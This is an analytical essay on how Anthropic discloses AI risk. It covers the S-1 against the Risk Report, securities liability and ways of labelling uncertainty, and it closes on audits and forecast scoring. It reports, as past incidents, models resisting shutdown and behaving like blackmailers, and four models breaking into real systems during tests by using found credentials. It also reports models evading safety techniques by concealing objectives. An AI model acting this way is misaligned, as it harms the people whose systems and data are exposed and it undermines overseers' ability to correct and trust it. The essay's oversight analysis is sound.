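SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict. It has no similar provision for its ban on misleading statements, so a federal law that displaced the ban without replacing it would leave a gap. Depending on its wording, such a law might leave general consumer protection law in place. California could then keep suing over misleading safety claims, as it is doing now, but developers might no longer have to publish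 the risk assessments that anyone could check those claims against.

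## What changes when an AI developer sells shares to the public?

Even if Congress overrode every state AI law, developers would still face securities law when they raise money from investors. Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the SEC on October 26, about ten weeks after its August Risk Report. The two documents cover many of the same dangers for different readers.

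Anthropic began presenting the offering to investors on November 10, at an expected price of $70 to $78 a share (Anthropic, 2026). It set the final price at $83, and the shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

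### Ninety-three pages of warnings

The risk factors section takes up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing. SpaceX, a rocket company and rival AI developer, used 38 of more than 250 pages for its own, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600, though Meta went public in 2012, when risk sections were generally shorter.

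Much of the section concerns ordinary problems, such as keeping key staff and getting enough computing power. In the sentence that drew the most attention, quoted by ABC News, Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI could, without appropriate safeguards, pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The sentence's only claim about the present is that people have raised these concerns, which nobody disputes. Anthropic doesn't say there whether it shares them.

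Elsewhere in the section, Anthropic reports past incidents. AI models, including its own, have shown behavior resembling blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down, according to Mills. Four Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it found to get administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information.

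The company also warned investors that it might get worse at noticing such problems. Its models write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, and they have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic added that the entire insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

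### Beside the August Risk Report

News reports quote the filing on three subjects that Anthropic had also covered in August.

| Subject | Registration statement, October | Risk Report, August |
|---|---|---|
| Models acting out of control | Four models broke into real systems during tests; future systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" | Misalignment risk is "low", up from "very low", after incidents in cybersecurity tests |
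| Failed safeguards | People have got round safeguards and may do so again; safeguards may also not work as designed | Bioweapon filters were off for contractors for eleven months; about 50,000 people had access |
| Help with weapons | The most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could give malicious actors meaningful help | Risk from novel weapons is "low" with substantial uncertainty, with a percentage range for each step |

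The Risk Report is much more specific about failed safeguards than the filing. In the filing, Anthropic acknowledges that people have got round its safeguards but writes only that safeguards "may" fail to work, although its filters had already failed in that way. Investors sued Alphabet over similar wording, but Alphabet had kept its software flaw secret. Anthropic had published the gap in its filters two months before the filing, so a court would probably find that investors could have known about it. A lawsuit would be weaker still if the filing described the gap elsewhere.

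The filing is more specific about the break-ins. Anthropic told investors that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. But in its September assessment of the incidents, it had judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Both statements can be true, since a model can be reckless without having a goal of its own. But an investor who read only the statement to investors would think better of the models than Anthropic's assessment warrants.

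The filing sounds more alarming about weapons than the Risk Report does, but it gives less information about the size of the danger. The passages in the press contain no rating or probability for any of the three subjects. That is normal for a prospectus, because SEC rules require companies to discuss what makes an investment risky but not to estimate how likely each problem is.

The two documents conflict most over AI that does AI research. In the Risk Report, Anthropic treats this as a danger and concludes that its models have not yet doubled the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic presents such AI in the filing as its core business plan and claims that the company will lose to its rivals without it. A high score on a test of research ability would therefore worry readers who care about safety and please readers who might buy shares.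 A company in this position is tempted to describe its progress as slow to the first group and fast to the second. Because both documents are public, anyone can compare the two accounts.

### What Section 11 adds

Section 11 doesn't require intent, so Anthropic could be liable for a material false statement in the filing even if everyone who worked on the filing believed it. Suppose an engineer had found evidence that one of the four models tried to evade oversight, but the lawyers drafting the filing never heard about it. Buyers could still sue over the statement that the company had found no such evidence.

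Forecasts in the filing also carry more legal risk than usual, because the statutory safe harbor doesn't cover a first offering. Anthropic wrote that it expects future models to have weapons-related capabilities too. If that forecast is wrong, the company's only defense is the older rule from the casino case, though few shareholders would object to a model being less dangerous than expected.

Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, two of the banks that sold the shares, had their own reason to ask for evidence behind Anthropic's factual claims, because underwriters can escape liability by showing that they took care. The SEC does not check these claims for investors. According to the cover of the prospectus, no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

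If a false statement in the filing caused the shares to fall 10% below the offering price, buyers could claim roughly $8 billion in total, far more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation. But Section 11 excludes losses above the offering price. Someone who bought at $111.50 and sold at $90 would recover nothing under Section 11, because $90 is still above the $83 offering price. Courts also judge each statement as of the date the registration statement took effect, so the section doesn't cover what Anthropic learns or publishes later.

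No investor lawsuit over the filing had made the news by early December, a little over two weeks after trading began.

### Could investors sue over a Risk Report?

A Risk Report is not part of the registration statement unless the company incorporates it, so Section 11 normally doesn't apply. Rule 10b-5 can still apply because it isn't limited to filings. In *In re Carter-Wallace* (1998), the Second Circuit held that even advertisements in medical journals could support a fraud claim, since market professionals might use them to value the company that made the drug. The investors eventually lost because they had not given enough reason to infer intent.

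A lawsuit over a Risk Report could work the same way. Suppose a listed developer writes that its weapons filter covers every service, while its executives know it does not. The shares trade at $100. Five months later the truth comes out, the government suspends the model and the shares fall to $80. People who bought in those five months and still held the shares when the price fell could sue for their losses. They wouldn't need to have read the Risk Report, because courts presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects public statements about the company.

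The investors would have to show that the false statement was material. Anthropic has made that easier in its own case by telling investors that a significant safety incident involving any developer's frontier AI could harm Anthropic's business. After that warning, it would struggle to argue that investors didn't care whether its own filters worked.

The main obstacle for investors who sue is showing scienter, meaning intent to deceive or recklessness. Before they can demand internal documents, they must identify particular facts that strongly suggest it. A developer that publishes its internal disagreements gives them some of those facts. Anthropic called Mythos 5's criticisms of the August Risk Report fair, and an investor's lawyer would quote those criticisms early in a complaint. Anthropic would have a good answer, that a company trying to deceive people would not print the criticism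 in the same document, but a cautious lawyer would prefer to avoid having to make that argument.

Now that Anthropic is listed, it can use the safe harbor for some forecasts in later Risk Reports, but not for its ratings of current risk or its descriptions of safeguards.

### Frank, or toned down?

Mills calls Anthropic's filing "an unusually candid warning", and good evidence supports that description. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues closely read the AI warnings of 50 listed companies and found no mention of dangerous AI capabilities. Anthropic discussed these capabilities at length and described break-ins by its own models.

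Mowshowitz reads the filing almost the opposite way. He argues that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as a routine problem, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. In his view, Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

Statements by Anthropic staff support his reading. Nolan reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10% in September. "Concerns have been raised within our organization" is a very mild description of the chief executive's estimate. An investor would have trouble suing over the omission, since Amodei's views are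 well known.

The warning about humanity is also weak evidence of candor because it does the company little harm and may protect it. The share price jumped 34% at the opening, which suggests that the warning deterred few investors, and after a disaster shareholders would struggle to claim that the company hadn't mentioned the possibility.

Critics can also fairly point out that a risk factor doesn't commit the company to anything. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. As a public benefit corporation, it does have a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose, which is to develop AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce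 that duty, even though a catastrophe could kill people who own no shares. At a listed company, those suing must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares.

Anthropic's shareholders can't easily vote for better safety reports either. A company controlled by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally chooses the majority of the board. Lawsuits are therefore one of the few ways outside investors can influence what Anthropic publishes.

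Mills is right about the break-ins, which Anthropic described in enough detail for someone to disprove its account if it were false. But Mowshowitz has the better argument about the chance of catastrophe.

### Will lawyers flatten the next Risk Report?

Investor liability will probably make the factual parts of safety reports more accurate and the judgments blander. If a draft says "our filter screens every conversation," a lawyer at a listed company will ask for the logs. If someone had asked for logs from every platform in February, Anthropic might have found the gap on its contractors' platforms before it published its ratings.

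The same lawyer has less reason to keep estimates such as Anthropic's percentages for novel biological weapons. A sincere guess outside a registration statement carries little risk under Rule 10b-5. But lawyers tend to guard against unlikely lawsuits too, and four organizations are already using AI developers' frank warnings against the developers in a California court. Companies' annual reports became less factual for years even though investors seemed to reward facts, so managers may choose vaguer wording before there is a real legal threat.

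Other developers provide little evidence on how going public affects what a company discloses. Google, Microsoft and Meta have been listed for years, and as of August none of them had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its failed filters. OpenAI, which is private, had not done so either.

OpenAI filed confidentially for its own offering in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so outsiders can't yet see how it describes catastrophic risk to investors. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since delayed the offering to 2027. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) link the delay to concerns about AI safety in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*.

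Anthropic's next Risk Report will provide an earlier test, because the company's policy calls for one within six months of August's. The policy requires test results and a description of safeguards, so lawyers can't simply delete those. It doesn't require percentages, and Anthropic disclosed the August dispute over the misalignment rating by publishing a review by its own model. If the next report still includes percentages and disagreements of this kind, the worry about flattening will look exaggerated.

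## Which labels let a reader tell a measurement from an estimate?

Anthropic's policy requires test results in every Risk Report, but not a label that separates each result from the estimates based on it. Four other fields have written rules for labelling uncertain claims. Oil companies and climate scientists grade how sure they are. Accountants grade values by whether outsiders can observe the evidence behind them. US intelligence analysts have to state how likely something is and separate information from judgment.

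A finding from Anthropic's August report is a useful test of all four. Model 2 solved 62.8% of the problems in CoBench. Anthropic's threshold for a model being able to replace its research staff is 85%, so the result suggests that Model 2 can't yet do that.

### Barrels in the ground

Nobody can measure how much oil a company will eventually get out of a field, so engineers estimate it from wells, rock samples and pressure readings. SEC rules sort the estimates into proved, probable and possible reserves. eCFR's *Financial accounting and reporting for oil and gas producing activities* gives the current definitions. When engineers estimate statistically, the chance of recovering at least the estimated amount must be 90% or more for proved reserves, 50% or more for proved and probable reserves together, and 10% or more for all three together.

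Suppose an oil field has a 90% chance of yielding at least 100 million barrels, a 50% chance of at least 150 million and a 10% chance of at least 220 million. The company would report 100 million barrels as proved, 50 million as probable and 70 million as possible. If it estimated each category as a single figure, SEC's *Oil and Gas Rules* (2013) does not allow it to add the figures into one total, because the sum would hide the differences in certainty.

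The number of barrels is an estimate, but the label also depends on conditions that someone with access to the records could check, such as whether the board has approved the project. Proved oil must be in a known reservoir and profitable at average prices over the past twelve months. For areas that still need drilling, the company must have made a final investment decision, and the "mere intent to develop" is not enough.

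A reader can also test a label by checking how the estimate later changes. As engineers learn more about a field, an estimate that deserved the word "proved" should be much more likely to rise or stay the same than to fall. A reader can apply a similar test to a developer's ratings. Of the four ratings in Anthropic's February report, three have since gone up and none has gone down. The models became more capable in the meantime, so the increases are weak evidence that the original ratings were too low. The exception is known weapons, where Anthropic corrected the February rating itself.

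### How Shell filled the "proved" category

Between January and May 2004, Shell removed the equivalent of 4.47 billion barrels of oil and gas from its proved reserves, about 23% of what it had reported for the end of 2002. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Royal Dutch Petroleum Company* (2004), explains how Shell had come to count those barrels as proved. Shell agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

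Investors judge oil companies partly by their reserves replacement ratio, which compares the proved reserves a company adds with the amount it produces. Shell's ratio had lagged behind its competitors' for several years. In 1998, Shell told its local units to raise proved reserves in mature fields to the "expectation" figure, which in a statistical estimate is roughly the amount with even odds of being recovered. Nearly 40% of the proved reserves that Shell added that year came from this change. Shell disclosed the change publicly in only one sentence, which said that "[e]stimation methods have been refined during 1998".

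Shell also counted more than 550 million barrels' worth of gas in Gorgon, an undeveloped field off Australia, although it had no sales contract and had not made a final decision to develop the field. None of its partners in Gorgon had counted any. By December 2002, Shell's own staff considered the entry "dodgy", but it stayed in the accounts until 2004.

The SEC's definition let Shell employees identify the problem. After SEC staff published guidance on the definition in 2000 and 2001, employees could compare the company's guidelines with the rule. In February 2002, they told top executives that about 2.3 billion barrels might be at risk. Shell could later recalculate its figures for each year. It had reported replacing 56% of its production in 1999, but the corrected figure was −5%. Nobody could have made that correction if the company had only been required to describe its reserves as "substantial".

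But the definition didn't stop Shell from overstating its reserves every year from 1997 to 2002. The version then in force required "reasonable certainty" without giving a percentage, which made it easier to interpret loosely. A percentage alone would probably not have prevented the overstatement, because Shell's only auditor for its worldwide reserves was a retired engineer who worked part-time, had no staff and reported to the managers he was auditing. He gave no unit an "unsatisfactory" rating from January 1999 until September 2003. Shell paid a $120 million penalty, and many of the later reforms dealt with checking, including annual audits of every major unit.

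### Market prices and the company's own assumptions

Companies that own shares, bonds or loans often have to report what these are worth today. Since about 2008, US accounting rules have required them to sort such values into three levels. A Level 1 value is a quoted price in an active market for an identical asset, such as a share in a listed company. A Level 2 value is based on other evidence outsiders can observe, such as yields on similar bonds. A Level 3 value depends on the company's own assumptions, for example about the future earnings of a start-up whose shares nobody trades.

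When a value combines several kinds of evidence, the company must label it with the lowest level of any input that makes a significant difference. A calculation with ten market interest rates and one important guess is therefore Level 3. Applying this rule to a risk report would give each conclusion the label of its weakest important premise. That would be useful because a page of test results can make a conclusion look better supported than it is.

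Investors seem to notice the levels. *Value Relevance of FAS No. 157 Fair Value Hierarchy Information* (Song, Thomas and Yi, 2010) used US banks' reports from 2008 and found that share prices reflected Level 1 and Level 2 values more strongly than Level 3 values. *Market pricing of banks' fair value assets reported under SFAS 157 since the 2008 financial crisis* (Goh, Li and colleagues, 2015) found a similar discount on Level 3 values between 2008 and 2011, which shrank over time.

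Distrust of the banks' estimates may explain only part of the discount. Many Level 3 assets were also hard to sell during the crisis, which would have lowered their value to investors even if the estimates were honest. But Song and colleagues found that share prices reflected Level 3 values more strongly at banks with strong corporate governance. That fits the idea that investors trust a company's assumptions more when they think somebody independent is checking them.

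The levels don't show how accurate a value is, since a Level 1 price can come from a bubble and a Level 3 estimate can turn out to be right. Companies also decide which inputs are "significant", so a company that wants to avoid the Level 3 label has some room to argue that its guess wasn't significant.

### What intelligence analysts have to separate

In 1951, US intelligence officials warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. He recalled in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording.

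The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, defines "very unlikely" as a 5% to 20% chance and "likely" as a 55% to 80% chance. Analysts may also state a confidence level, which describes how well supported a judgment is, but they must not put the confidence level and the likelihood in the same sentence.

ICD 203 also requires analysts to distinguish the information they have from their assumptions and judgments. It is the only one of the four systems with an explicit rule for this. If an argument depends on an assumption, analysts should state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. Where appropriate, they should list signs that would change their minds. They also have to say whether a major judgment differs from the one they published before.

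The confidence levels have worked badly. The National Intelligence University (2024) traces the problem to the first version of ICD 203, from 2007, which required confidence levels without defining them, and agencies developed different criteria. Sentences that combined likelihood with confidence confused senior readers, which led to the rule against combining them, but the confusion continued after 2015. Analysts also seem to choose "moderate" by default for most products.

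The paper was written in about 2019, so practice may have improved since, and it covers confidence levels, not the rule on information and judgment. It is still a warning to AI developers who might add "with moderate confidence" to their ratings, because readers learn very little from the phrase unless the developer explains what would have made its confidence high or low.

### How readers understand "very likely"

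The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, has its own scale. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the version below. ICD 203 uses some of the same words with different meanings.

| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
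| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Lowest term on the scale | "Almost no chance", 1–5% | "Exceptionally unlikely", 0–1% |

An event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" to an American intelligence analyst but only "unlikely" to a climate scientist. Anthropic called unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" in August without giving a range, so readers can't tell whether it was using either field's definition.

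The IPCC grades confidence separately, from "very low" to "very high", based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that each report author write down an estimate before the group discusses it, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether the public understands the IPCC's likelihood terms. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes their survey, which had almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. One group could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, while the other saw the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

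In every sample, people interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The IPCC uses "very likely" for a chance above 90%, but the average reader in Budescu's research took it to mean 62%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that putting the numbers in the sentence raised the share of people who read the terms as intended from 27% to 40%, still a minority.

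Budescu thinks the IPCC's definitions are part of the problem, because its ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are narrower and more extreme than what people usually mean. His team derived new ranges from the everyday usage of American participants and checked them against answers from Australia and Britain. About 40% of those answers fitted the new ranges, and 26% fitted the IPCC's. He recommends ranges that don't overlap and a number beside every term.

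A developer that writes "very unlikely" may alarm the public more than it intends if readers take the phrase to mean a higher probability than the developer has in mind. Someone who already trusts the developer might instead underestimate the risk, since people tend to interpret these terms in line with what they already believe (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022, *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*). Stating a probability range reduces both problems.

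Experts have trouble with the system too. Kause and colleagues surveyed IPCC authors and found that their interpretations only partly matched the official definitions. Among those who answered, 81% of physical scientists said they followed the guidance on confidence always or very frequently, compared with 50% of engineers. The experts gave a wider range for the same likelihood term when a statement carried "medium confidence" instead of "high confidence", although the term's official range doesn't change. In earlier interviews, some authors treated likelihood and confidence as interchangeable.

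### The CoBench result in four versions

The table shows Anthropic's finding rewritten under each set of rules. The numbers and grades are invented, except for the 62.8% score and the 85% threshold.

| System | How the finding might read |
|---|---|
| Oil reserves | Proved: Model 2 can solve 60% of such problems. Probable: another 12 points with better tools. Possible: another 15 points. |
| Asset values | The score, the threshold and the conclusion are all Level 3. |
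| US intelligence | Information: Model 2 solved 62.8% of the problems. Assumption: a model able to replace research staff would score about 85%. Judgment: Model 2 is very unlikely (5–20%) to be able to replace them. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because the test covers only one part of research. |
| IPCC | Model 2 cannot yet replace research staff (medium evidence, medium agreement, medium confidence). |

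The oil version gives the most information about what better tools might achieve. Its three figures add up to 87%, so there is at least a 10% chance that the model could pass the 85% mark. But the categories were designed for investors, who lose money when a company finds less oil than it promised, so the cautious figure for them is the lowest one. People worried about a dangerous capability need the highest figure, so a developer that published only "proved" capabilities would be understating the danger.

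Under the accounting rules, even the score gets the lowest grade, because outsiders can't obtain Anthropic's internal problems and run the test. Readers can tell from that grade that they have to trust the company for everything in the finding. But the grade also puts a counted result in the same category as the company's guess about what 85% means, so readers can't use it to tell a measurement from an estimate.

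The intelligence version lets a reader tell a measurement from an estimate, and it shows critics which assumption to attack. It is also the longest version, and its scale is a poor fit for catastrophes. Its lowest term covers 1% to 5%, while Anthropic's estimates for novel biological weapons go down to 1 in 20,000 per decade. The IPCC's lowest term covers everything from zero to 1%, which is too broad to help, so a developer would have to give the number for very rare disasters.

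Only the IPCC version shows how far experts agree. That would have been useful on the related question of whether AI had doubled the pace of research, on which METR and Anthropic differed. But the IPCC version omits the test score. It also gives no probability, because the IPCC's rules generally reserve likelihood terms for high-confidence findings. Readers get a general statement followed by a grade, which Future Earth's *Medium confusion* compares to writing "we think that".

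### Why "low" can't do two jobs

Suppose two developers each estimate a 1% chance that their model will cause a serious accident. The first has tested its model for years and is sure that the figure is close to 1%. The second has hardly tested. It thinks there is a 90% chance that its model is very safe, with a risk of 0.1%, and a 10% chance that something is badly wrong, with a risk of 9.1%. The average is also 1%:

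0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9.1% = 1%

Both developers could write "low". If they had to decide today, with no chance to learn more, the two models would be equally risky choices. But another month of testing would probably change the first developer's estimate little, while the second might discover that its model is nine times as dangerous as its published estimate suggests. A regulator deciding whether to demand more tests needs to know which case it faces, and can't tell from the word "low".

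The problem gets worse when a rating changes. If the second developer moves from "low" to "medium", it may have found a new danger, or it may just have become less sure of its old evidence. Anthropic says it moved from "very low" to "low" on misalignment mostly because it had become less sure, but readers could not have learned this from the labels alone. The word "risk" also covers how bad the harm would be, which makes a change in rating even harder to interpret.

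Likelihood and confidence aren't fully independent, though. The National Intelligence University gives the example of an analyst who writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, then expresses low confidence in that judgment. This makes little sense, because poor evidence can't justify near certainty. Likewise, a developer with little evidence usually can't justify a "very low" likelihood, unless the event is so rare in general that even an untested model is unlikely to cause it.

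So a developer needs two scales, but should expect readers to question some combinations. In 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried something like this, using a percentage for the probability of a judgment and a letter for the quality of the sources, but it dropped the experiment. A short explanation would probably serve readers better than a letter, for example: "We estimate 1%. We have run only two of the five tests we planned, and the other three could raise this to 9%."

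### Are numbers for unprecedented events just false precision?

No AI model has caused a catastrophe on the scale that risk reports discuss, so nobody can calculate from past cases how often one occurs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that loss of control in particular lacks relevant historical data. It also warns that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare very different risks. A figure such as 1.3% looks like a measurement even when it is an estimate, and a journalist or official who copies it into a table may leave out its caveats.

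This argument works well against single figures with decimal places, but it is much weaker as a case for using words instead. A developer that calls a risk "low" and releases the model has estimated that the risk is small enough to accept, and leaving out the number only makes that estimate harder to dispute. A developer can honestly show how little it knows by giving a wide range. Anthropic's lowest and highest estimates for novel weapons differ by a factor of 400, so few readers will mistake them for measurements.

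Nobody can check a one-in-20,000 risk estimate by waiting to see what happens, but people can check some of the steps behind it. A developer could forecast how many groups it will catch seeking help with weapons in the next six months, or the chance that one of its filters will be off for more than a day. If events with a forecast chance of 5% keep happening a third of the time, readers have reason to doubt the same team's estimates of rarer events. A good record on ordinary failures would be weaker evidence, because a team that predicts outages well may still predict catastrophes badly.

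Sometimes the evidence is too weak to support even a range. When IPCC authors can't measure something or poorly understand what drives it, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell them to describe the evidence and the extent of agreement without assigning a confidence level. They also forbid authors to use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. A developer in that position could write, "We have limited evidence on whether our model hides its abilities from us, our staff disagree, and we can't give a useful range." Readers would learn more from that than from "low", though they might find it uncomfortable in a report on a model already in use.

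## Who can check each kind of claim, and how?

Readers can tell from a label such as "measurement" or "judgment" how to check a claim, but many checks require access they don't have. Outside laboratories, auditors, expert reviewers and people who keep old copies of company policies can each do some of the checking.

### Repeating a test

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) is a checklist of what a developer should disclose about a test of chemical or biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, revised after comments from 23 experts, some of them at AI companies. The developer should state how many questions the test had, who or what graded the answers, which version of the model was tested, how many times, and with which safeguards on. It should also describe the prompts, tools and computing time the testers used to get the model's best performance.

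Other criteria help readers judge whether the test was good. The developer should publish a sample question and, where possible, the scores of human experts. It should say which scores would count for or against a dangerous capability, and whether it chose those thresholds before it saw the results. If some details are dangerous to publish, the developer can show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives similar advice from government AI safety bodies, including those of France and Singapore.

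Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to three reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published before it existed. For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one report gave some of the required information. No report met the other seven. None included a sample question or specified what evidence would have changed its conclusions. All three researchers were applying a standard they had helped write, but they sent their scores to the companies for comment.

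Missing details can change what a score means. OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the earlier o1. OpenAI used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format but had not explained that an easier format might hide an improvement.

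Google DeepMind's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others, although one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test.

McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe. STREAM assesses only the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks for describing a useless test perfectly. Many published results would fail even a basic version of it. In EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a database of results from AI tests of all kinds, 78% of results lack at least one detail about how the test was set up, most often the limit on the model's output length.

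### Which safety claims could anyone reproduce?

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) ask NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to set rules for papers that call a model safe enough. They distinguish five common types of claim.

| Example of a claim | What a checker needs | What developers usually leave out |
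|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | Prompts, grading rules, model version | Prompts, instructions to graders, reasons for the threshold |
| Training cut toxic answers by 80% | Training settings, the system that scored answers in training, the original model, the tests | The scoring system and the testing software |
| Outside testers found no help with weapons above the threshold | Test protocol, the threshold and the reasons for it | The protocol and the reasons |
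| The model refuses 99% of attempts to trick it | The attempts, the model's written principles, scoring guide, model version | The attempts and the scoring guide |
| The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, testers' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method and independent access |

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the claims with the greatest consequences are often the least reproducible, a pattern they call "evidential inversion". Some of this is unavoidable, because the last claim in the table is a judgment that no test can settle. Developers should still report the method and scope behind that judgment, because critics need both to dispute it.

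Under the proposal, researchers would publish their test materials unless publication was dangerous, in which case a confidential panel would examine them. If even a panel could not see the materials, the researchers could mention a claim based on them as background but could not use it to argue that a model was below a threshold or ready for release. It is sensible to limit how a claim can be used when fewer people can check the evidence for it. But the proposal would apply only to papers submitted to the conference, not to the risk reports that developers publish themselves.

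### Comparing statements of practice with records

Suppose a developer writes that its weapons filter screens every conversation. An auditor could use billing or access records to list every service where people can use the models. For a sample of days, the auditor would then compare the number of conversations on each service with the number the filter screened. If the numbers differed, the statement would be false.

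It matters that the auditor starts with the list of services rather than the filter's own logs. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the bioweapon filters and their logs were off at the same time, so an auditor who read only the logs would have found no sign of a problem. Starting from the list, the auditor might have noticed that these platforms had no filter logs.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how much an auditor had to take on trust. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and draws conclusions mostly about one system. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception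 by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2, in the near term, for the most advanced developers. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds and to withdraw it when those conditions change. For example, a finding that filters covered every service would lapse when the company opened a new one. Several of these researchers work for organizations that assess AI models and could benefit from demand for audits. But Anthropic's experience supports their argument, because the company was checking its own work when it missed the gap on its contractor platforms for eleven months.

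METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a lighter kind of check. METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability. It then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview is very little evidence.

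METR's follow-up questions were more productive. Anthropic first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure is a concern because it can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also asked whether staff had raised any concerns through whistleblowing channels. Anthropic said it had received no reports of policy violations related to sabotage, but this is less reassuring because California's AI law protects only some of the staff who might report them.

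Anthropic also plans to have a third party check about once a year whether it followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The reviewer could find out whether the right people approved a Risk Report, but the policy limits the review to procedure, so the review wouldn't establish whether the report's safeguards worked.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster has to state in advance what will count as being right. A developer could write, "There is a 20% chance that our weapons filter will be off on a live service for more than 24 hours in a row before June 30, 2027, according to our service logs." This forecast specifies the event, the deadline and the evidence that will settle the question. But if no outsider can see the logs, only the developer can check whether the event happened.

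The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

The 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if the filter stays on and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it fails.

Forecasters get the best (lowest) average score by giving their honest estimate. If the true chance is 20%, a developer that says so can expect an average of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. One that says 5% to look safer can expect about 0.18, and one that says 50% will get 0.25.

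A single result says little about how accurate a developer's forecasts are, so developers need to make many. If a developer makes forty well-calibrated forecasts of 5% each, about two of the events should happen, and the average Brier score (where lower is better) would be about 0.05. If thirteen happen, the average rises to about 0.30.

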